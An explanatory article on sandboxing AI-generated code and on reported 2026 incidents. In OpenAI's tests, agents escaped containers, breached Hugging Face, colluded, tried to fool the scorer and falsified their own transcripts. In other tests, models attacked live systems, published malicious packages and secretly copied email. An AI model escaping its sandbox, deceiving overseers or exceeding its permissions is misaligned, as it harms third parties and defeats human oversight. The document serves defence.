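As the load grew, programs slowed down whether they ran directly on the host, in ordinary containers or in gVisor. They all depended on the same locks in the host's kernel, which let only one process at a time change certain shared data. The program in Firecracker was slower at first, while the microVM obtained its memory from the host. After that, other microVMs didn't affect it, because its guest kernel managed the memory the microVM already had.

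### Stopping runaway code

A program can cause trouble without opening a forbidden file. An endless loop can keep a processor core busy, and a faulty program can use up the memory, fill the disk or start thousands of copies of itself. Each request may be permitted, so the sandbox also has to limit the total resources the program uses.

On Linux, operators set most of these limits with control groups, which apply each limit to the combined usage of all the processes in a sandbox. Older limits often apply to each process separately, so a program limited to 1 GB per process can use 50 GB by starting 50 processes.

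The table gives examples of limits, though suitable values depend on the task.

| Limit | Example | What happens when the program reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 50 milliseconds in every 100 | the kernel pauses the program until the next period |
| Memory | 2 GB | the kernel tries to free some memory, then ends a process |
| Number of processes | 100 | the kernel refuses to start another |
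| Disk space | 10 GB | further writing fails |
| Elapsed time | 10 minutes | the harness ends everything in the sandbox |

A limit on processor time slows an endless loop but doesn't end it. A program that waits for a reply that never comes uses almost no processor time, yet it can hold up the agent indefinitely. The harness therefore also needs a limit on elapsed time. When that time is up, the harness has to end every process in the sandbox, because background processes can keep running after the program that started them ends.

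The limit on processes stops a program from repeatedly doubling its number of processes. Starting from one process, the program would have 1,024 after ten doublings. With a limit of 100, it reaches 64 after six, and the kernel stops the doubling partway through the seventh.

Control groups can limit how fast a program reads from and writes to disk, but not how much space it fills. The operator needs a disk quota or a fixed-size virtual disk to limit that. A microVM starts with a set amount of memory and usually a fixed-size virtual disk, so a runaway program can fill only those. The program can still keep the host's processor busy unless the host also limits the microVM's processor time.

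Limits that are too low also cause problems. Compiling a large project can take several gigabytes of memory, and if the kernel kills the compiler, the agent may see only the word "Killed" and start changing correct code. The harness can prevent this by telling the model which limit the program reached.

The limits also have to be outside the program's control. *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a classification from March 2026 that treats resource limits as a separate layer of a sandbox and rates the strength of each layer from 0 to 4. A rule that the program can ignore scores 1, and one that the kernel enforces and nobody can undo while the program runs scores 3. A time limit that a generated script is supposed to check for itself would therefore score 1.

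### Shared hardware

Two virtual machines with separate kernels may still run on the same processor and share its caches, which are small stores of recently used data. A program in one may be able to infer something about the other by timing its own operations. Such an indirect source of information is called a side channel, and attacks that exploit Spectre rely on one. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* examines another side channel, changes in a processor's clock speed, in containers, gVisor and Firecracker.

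A system-call filter offers little protection here, because a program can often execute instructions and measure time without the kernel's help.

Cloud companies can reduce the risk from side channels by installing processor and kernel updates and by not letting two customers use the same core at the same time. Giving a customer a whole machine is the most expensive option. A side channel usually reveals information but doesn't give the program control of the host, so the program still needs a way to send the information out, such as a network connection.

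### The NCSC's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had done things nobody had authorised. Formal guidance will replace the advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants agents always to run in a sandbox. The NCSC sets out a scale for isolating the computer itself, from running the agent beside other software with no isolation to giving it dedicated hardware. An organisation should decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk to accept before choosing its controls.

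*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) divides the boundary into five parts: where the code runs, what it can do on that machine, which networks it can reach, which accounts and passwords it can use, and which data it can read. A microVM deals mainly with the first two, so it gives little protection if the agent inside it holds the password to the company's database.

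The NCSC also warns that an agent might escape by exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. One way to layer isolation is to run a container inside a virtual machine. The container can deny the program administrator rights in the guest system, which makes it harder for the program to attack the guest kernel or the simulated devices. If the container fails, the hypervisor still separates the program from the host.

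If the container and the virtual machine each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only once in 10,000 cases. In practice, the two layers can have a weakness in common. For example, if the operator shares a folder of host files with the virtual machine and then with the container, a program can damage those files without breaking through either layer.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the place where the agent runs code from the supporting systems and the model. For example, if the harness runs in the same virtual machine as the generated code, a program that escapes from its container might change the harness's approval rules or delete its logs. Running the harness outside the virtual machine protects it much better.

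Operators must also be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner reports that stopping the agent's own process may not be enough, and that operators may also need to, for example, cut its network access and its connection to the model. Virtual machines help because the host can shut one down without relying on any software inside it. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

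NVIDIA recommends a microVM, a Kata container or a full virtual machine, so that the sandbox doesn't use the host's kernel. Dartmouth College's *Securing Agentic Workflows* strongly recommends full virtualization but doesn't require it.

### The case for containers

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues write in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) that much open-source agent software uses standard Docker containers for their performance and compatibility, while the largest cloud providers typically use microVMs or gVisor.

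Compatibility can be a serious obstacle. A microVM needs the processor's support for virtualization, and rented cloud servers, which are often virtual machines themselves, don't always provide it. Giving a virtual machine access to a graphics processor can take extra work, and gVisor doesn't support every Linux feature. A company that already runs its software in containers can put an agent in one without changing much, and doesn't have to keep guest kernels up to date.

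The overhead of isolation matters mainly for services that run thousands of very short jobs, each in a new sandbox. Even there, a microVM may be fast enough, because Amazon built Firecracker, which runs microVMs, for this kind of service.

Containers also make sense for code the operator trusts. Docker recommends sandboxes that share the host's kernel for automated builds and most production workloads. If a company has reviewed a program and runs it on a machine with nothing else of value, a second kernel adds little protection. Generated code that nobody has reviewed doesn't count as trusted, even if the user is honest.

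A program in a "container" doesn't always use the host's kernel. gVisor and Kata both run containers, and Docker Sandbox is a microVM, as the University of Cambridge explains. On a Mac or Windows computer, Docker normally runs its Linux containers inside a virtual machine. Anthropic says that its chat service claude.ai runs code in an "ephemeral container", which means a temporary one, but this description doesn't specify which kernel handles the system calls.

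An operator who uses ordinary containers can make them safer. Anthropic advises developers to give an agent access only to the folders it needs, preferably read-only, and to remove Linux capabilities, which are individual administrator rights such as changing network settings. These steps limit what a program can do, but the host's kernel still handles its system calls.

For a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, Marchand and colleagues added weaknesses to containers. Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview, which they tested later, saturated the benchmark. The benchmark doesn't measure how often a well-configured, fully updated container fails. It also excludes escapes from hypervisors, so it can't show how much safer a virtual machine would be.

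Dinaburg, a researcher quoted by Fame Systems, considers regular virtual machines no longer sufficient for AI agents because they offer too many points of attack. He recommends minimal ones, called microVMs, such as Firecracker. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs with access-control systems on the same benchmark. For now, the preference for microVMs rests mainly on how many separate parts would have to fail, because there is little evidence on how often those parts fail.

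## Network access, credentials and files that leave the sandbox

A program in a correctly working microVM can still send a company's customer list to a stranger if the operator has put the list in the virtual machine and given the machine internet access. The operator therefore has to decide which connections, passwords and files the program needs, and provide only those.

### Limiting network connections

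Egress control limits the connections that code can open to the outside. The strictest form gives the sandbox no network device, so every attempt to connect fails. The program that totals `stock.csv` would work just as well without one.

Other tasks need something from the internet, most often software packages. The operator can set a firewall outside the sandbox to allow connections only to listed addresses. But large hosting companies serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses, so allowing one address may also allow many sites the operator doesn't want. A proxy outside the sandbox gives finer control, because it checks the name of the site against a list before opening a connection for the program. The firewall blocks any connection that doesn't go through the proxy.

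Even a short list of permitted sites can allow too much. An agent may need a code-hosting site to download a library, but anyone can open an account there, so the same permission would let a program upload a private file to a stranger's account. The proxy can refuse uploads, but a program can still leak small amounts of data in the text of its download requests. A company can instead keep its own store of approved packages, so that the sandbox never contacts the public internet. The store then becomes part of the sandbox's boundary and has to withstand attacks from inside.

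Operators can easily overlook name lookups and the internal network. To find a site's address, a computer sends the site's name to a server, possibly one that a stranger runs, so the sandbox should be able to look up only the listed names. A program may also be able to reach other machines inside the company, and in many clouds it can get the credentials of the machine it runs on from an internal address. The rules therefore have to cover internal addresses too.

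### Credentials, inputs and logs

A credential is a password, key or token that a program uses to get access to a service. Suppose an agent has to read stock records from a company's database. With the developer's password, it could also change the prices, and anyone who stole the password could use it until someone changed it. The operator could instead issue a token that can only read the stock table and expires after 15 minutes. If the agent sends the token to a stranger after five minutes, the stranger can read the table for ten minutes but can't change it. Ten minutes is still long enough to copy the whole table, so the short expiry limits later misuse more than it protects the data.

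The token can also stay outside the sandbox. The program sends its request without the token, and the proxy checks the request, adds the token and passes it on. The program can still misuse the database while it runs, but it can't steal the token. If each sandbox has its own token, the operator can cancel one sandbox's token without cutting off the others, and the database's records show which sandbox made each request.

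A program that only reads a file should get a read-only copy and a separate folder for its results. This protects the original from changes, but the program can still read the contents.

After the task, the operator should delete the whole environment. Otherwise a program could leave behind a background process or an altered tool that affects the next task. Deletion can't undo anything the program did elsewhere, such as opening an account on a website.

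Logs belong outside the sandbox, where the program can't rewrite them. The proxy can log connections, and the host can log when the virtual machine started and which limits it reached. These logs show what crossed the boundary but little of what happened inside the sandbox. They prevent harm only if a person or another program acts on them in time.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 workers in Hugging Face's production system, obtained credentials and some internal data, and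 downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI had given the agents an internal package store, partly so that their containers wouldn't have to contact public sites. The store had flaws that its developer didn't know about, and it became the agents' main route to the internet. On 9 July, two agents gained control of the virtual machine that ran their containers. One then tried to connect to the internet directly, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It instead reached the internet through the package store, which the controls allowed it to use.

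Many of the agents also shared one credential for the store, which wasn't designed to keep its users apart, so agents that should have been isolated could communicate with each other. OpenAI gave access to the agents' records to two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

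On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the store stopped working, investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have led it to respond earlier. It now says that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after the fact.

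The accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks, some of which were impossible. Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and read a large set of transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say the report discloses every removal that was important to their conclusions.

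Their investigation also supports keeping logs outside the sandbox. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. The falsifications they saw were all small, but they could mislead an investigator who relied only on such transcripts.

On 19 July, agents found a signing key that a different model's agents had left in the package store during an earlier test, and used it to regain administrator access. The key was in storage that the containers shared, so deleting each container wouldn't have prevented this.

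In response, OpenAI required microVMs for all work in this research environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. It later removed the package store. In the longer term, it plans to put network controls both at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure, so that a program would have to get past two independent sets of controls.

### Tests that were connected to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had left the models with internet access, so they didn't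 have to break out of a sandbox. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access and were in a simulation.

Anthropic says that checking every connection before the tests could have prevented the incidents, and that live monitoring would have revealed the problem sooner. The earliest incident dates from April, about three months before the review. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. One of the three models stopped after concluding that its target was real, but another continued its attack. Three incidents in different tests are weak evidence of which models are safer.

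Anthropic later reported a fourth incident in tests built by the same company, again caused by the wrong network setting. It also searched a larger set of transcripts, using a first scan to select 9.2 million for its own model, Claude, to examine. Anthropic reports that the search found the four known incidents again but no others as severe. This result depends partly on how well Claude recognises such behaviour.

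The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed internet access in the tests it reported in August so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

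The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out. The network rules were too permissive for this evaluation, and AISI had no monitoring designed to stop an agent during a test. General security monitoring detected unusual transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, but it differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, in 1 of its 35. But the runs weren't independent, and a fresh virtual machine for each one couldn't make them so. One agent left accounts and files on the public internet, with instructions for using them, and later agents found and used them.

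AISI's figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, because AISI counted any action outside the test's scope, while Anthropic counted unauthorised access to real organisations.

### What changed afterwards

AISI now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is adding narrower network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and, according to Reuters, resumed them by 31 August with new safeguards. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists stronger sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training. Anthropic also introduced rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company moved 150 product engineers to work mainly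 on security.

These changes don't seem to have ended the problem. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for a second time. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. These episodes aren't necessarily breaches, so their number doesn't show how often safeguards failed.

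In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them, and OpenAI wasn't sure why it had written them. An agent with permission to send email could do this without escaping its sandbox. Whatever the agent's reasons, a mail service that accepted only approved recipients would limit the damage.

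### Whether machine code played a part

Nothing in these reports suggests that the incidents depended on a model's ability to write machine code. Anthropic describes a Python package, and AISI describes messages, false accounts and proposed changes to source code. OpenAI's security lessons concern connections, credentials, supporting services and monitoring.

Native code is most likely to have mattered on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get out of a container. Attacks on a kernel usually involve native code, but in describing this step OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents compiled the code from source or wrote any machine instructions directly. A compiler would probably have been enough. Fixing the kernel or using a separate one would have helped in either case. A filter that removed machine code from the agents' output would still have left the internet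 route through the package store open.

### When a file leaves the sandbox

A sandbox confines a program only while the program runs inside it. Suppose an agent compiles `total` in a microVM with no network, and Anna copies the finished file to her laptop. When she runs it there, the program has her permissions and can open her files, including `letters.txt`.

A program that passes a test in the sandbox may still be unsafe elsewhere. It may behave differently on a certain date, with a larger input or when it has a network connection. A program can also do damage without being malicious. A command that deletes old temporary files may be harmless in an empty virtual machine but delete a user's work on a laptop.

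Build files and packages can also run code after they leave the sandbox. A model in Anthropic's tests published a malicious package that stayed online for about an hour. In that time, 15 real systems ran it, including a security company's automatic scanner, from which the model obtained credentials. By contrast, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code from AISI's tests opened it in an isolated environment.

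Internal systems may automatically run a file that leaves the sandbox. During the OpenAI incident, an agent replaced a trusted container image (the set of files from which a container starts) in the package store with its own version. OpenAI's infrastructure could have run the replacement the next time it needed that image, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

### Rebuilding from reviewed source

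The safest way to take a generated program out of a sandbox is usually to copy out its source and not the binary. A person or a checking tool reviews the source and the build file. A clean machine then compiles the source with a compiler that the agent couldn't change and libraries whose hashes match a fixed list. The build should run without a network connection, so that it can't download anything the reviewer hasn't seen.

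Anna would then use the newly built `total` and delete the agent's copy, so the agent could no longer add anything to the binary that wasn't in the source. The reviewer could still overlook a bad instruction in the source, so the new program should also get no more access than it needs.

Rebuilding is less practical for a program with thousands of users. Most will download a ready-made binary and need a way to check whether it came from the published source. Reproducible builds make this possible. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce exactly the same bytes.

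Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. A compiler may store the build time or the programmer's folder name in the file it produces. A build tool may combine files in whatever order the disk lists them. Developers have to remove such differences, for example by using the date of the last source change instead of the current time. They also have to record the exact version of every tool.

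Several people can then build the program on separate machines and compare hashes. If the published binary has the same hash as theirs, it matches the source, unless their machines have all been altered in the same way. If one byte differs, the hashes differ too, and someone has to compare the files to find out whether the cause is a harmless timestamp or a secret command.

A reproducible build also reproduces every mistake in the source. If the source contains a command to delete the wrong folder, every builder will get the same program with the same error.

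### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a user check where a file came from. The publisher calculates the file's hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the file is safe or that it was built from any particular source code.

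In 2020, the software company SolarWinds found that attackers had added malicious code to some of its updates during the build. The updates had valid signatures because the company had signed the altered files. Independent builders with the source code could have noticed that their binaries didn't match the released ones, but SolarWinds didn't publish that code.

An agent shouldn't have access to a signing key, because it could use the key to make its own binary look like an official release. A separate service should hold the key and sign only files that a clean machine has built from approved source. If someone steals the key anyway, the publisher can revoke it, but users who don't check for revocations may still trust files signed with it.

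### Thompson's argument about compilers

Rebuilding and comparing hashes both assume that the compiler translates source code faithfully. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, questioned this assumption in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His argument uses a C compiler written in C. Programmers build each new version of such a compiler with the previous one.

Suppose someone changes a compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The change would be visible in the compiler's source code but not in the password program's.

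The attacker now also makes the compiler recognise its own source and add both changes whenever it compiles that source. The attacker builds this version once, installs it and restores the original source. From then on, the source of both programs is clean, but every compiler built with the altered binary contains the changes and passes them on.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect a user from untrusted code, and that the compiler trick he described could also work in an assembler, a loader or even the processor's microcode. Reproducible builds don't solve the problem by themselves, because builders who all use the same altered compiler will get identical binaries with the same backdoor.

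David A. Wheeler later described a practical check called diverse double-compiling. It needs the compiler's source and a second, unrelated compiler:

1. The second compiler builds the first compiler's source. The result contains different instructions from the original binary, but it should behave as the source specifies.
2. This result then builds the same source again. Because it should behave like the original compiler, it should now produce the same bytes as the original binary.

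If the bytes match, the original binary corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler or another tool contains a matching trick. To pass the check, an attacker would have to alter two unrelated compilers in compatible ways. The build also has to be reproducible, or the files will differ for harmless reasons.

A simpler version of Thompson's attack happened in 2015, when altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming software, added malicious code to iPhone apps without their developers' knowledge. Downloading Xcode from Apple would have prevented this. For most people who run generated code, a mistake in the source is much more likely than an altered version of a well-known compiler. An agent that can replace the compiler on a shared build machine makes an altered compiler more likely, so the agent should not have access to that machine.

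Software fault isolation avoids part of the problem because its checker doesn't rely on the compiler, but a malicious compiler could still make `total` return the wrong number.

### Running an unknown executable

Suppose an online service receives a model-generated executable and Anna's `stock.csv`, but not the executable's source code. The program might total the stock, or it might attack other computers. The service needs only the total back, which should be a signed 32-bit integer.

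The service first stores the executable as ordinary data and records its hash, without running it on the host. It then starts a new microVM with a read-only disk containing the executable and a copy of `stock.csv`. The table lists the other settings and what each can achieve.

| Measure | Harm it limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh microVM for this job | damage to the host and to other customers' jobs | flaws in the hypervisor or Firecracker, and side channels in shared hardware |
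| An unprivileged user inside the microVM | changes to the guest system and some attacks on its kernel | flaws in the guest kernel that any user can exploit |
| No network device | sending data out or attacking other computers | data that leaves in the result |
| No passwords, keys or shared folders | theft of credentials and changes to files on the host | the program can read the copy of `stock.csv` |
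| One processor core, 512 MB of memory, 64 processes, 1 GB of disk and 60 seconds | endless loops and programs that use up the machine | the job can use everything up to its limits |
| A result of at most 16 bytes | floods of output and most hidden data | a few bytes of data, or a false total |
| Deletion of the microVM and its disks | effects on the next job | the result and the logs, which the service keeps |

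These limits suit a small calculation. A program that compiles a large project or edits a video would need higher limits, but raising them would also let a faulty program use more resources.

With no network device, the program needs another way to return its answer. The service can give the microVM a simple virtual serial port that sends bytes to the host, which reads at most 16 of them. This is safer than mounting the microVM's writable disk on the host, because the program could have corrupted the disk's file system to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel.

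The host then treats the bytes as untrusted data. Possible answers range from −2,147,483,648, which takes 11 characters, to 2,147,483,647. The host accepts only an optional minus sign followed by digits, and only if the number is within this range. It does this check before putting the bytes into a command or a web page. If an agent is waiting for the answer, the check also keeps instructions hidden in the program's output from reaching the model.

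A document or picture is harder to check than a smaller result. Software that opens pictures is complicated and may have flaws, so the service can first convert the picture to a simpler format in another sandbox. Text is easy to display safely, but it may contain a prompt injection, so the agent that reads it should not have permissions that would make a hidden instruction dangerous.

When the program ends or its 60 seconds are up, the host shuts down the microVM and deletes its disks. It records the executable's hash, the start and end times, any limits reached and the result in a log that the program could not access. The service can use the hash to recognise the same file if it arrives again, although changing even one byte of the file would change the hash.

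None of these measures can confirm that the total is right. If a wrong total could cause an expensive order, the service should compare it with the total from a short program that a person has reviewed, or have someone check it before the order goes out.

The limits also apply to each job separately. A customer who submits 10,000 jobs that each use the full minute takes up about 167 hours of processor time without exceeding any limit, so the service also needs a limit for each customer.
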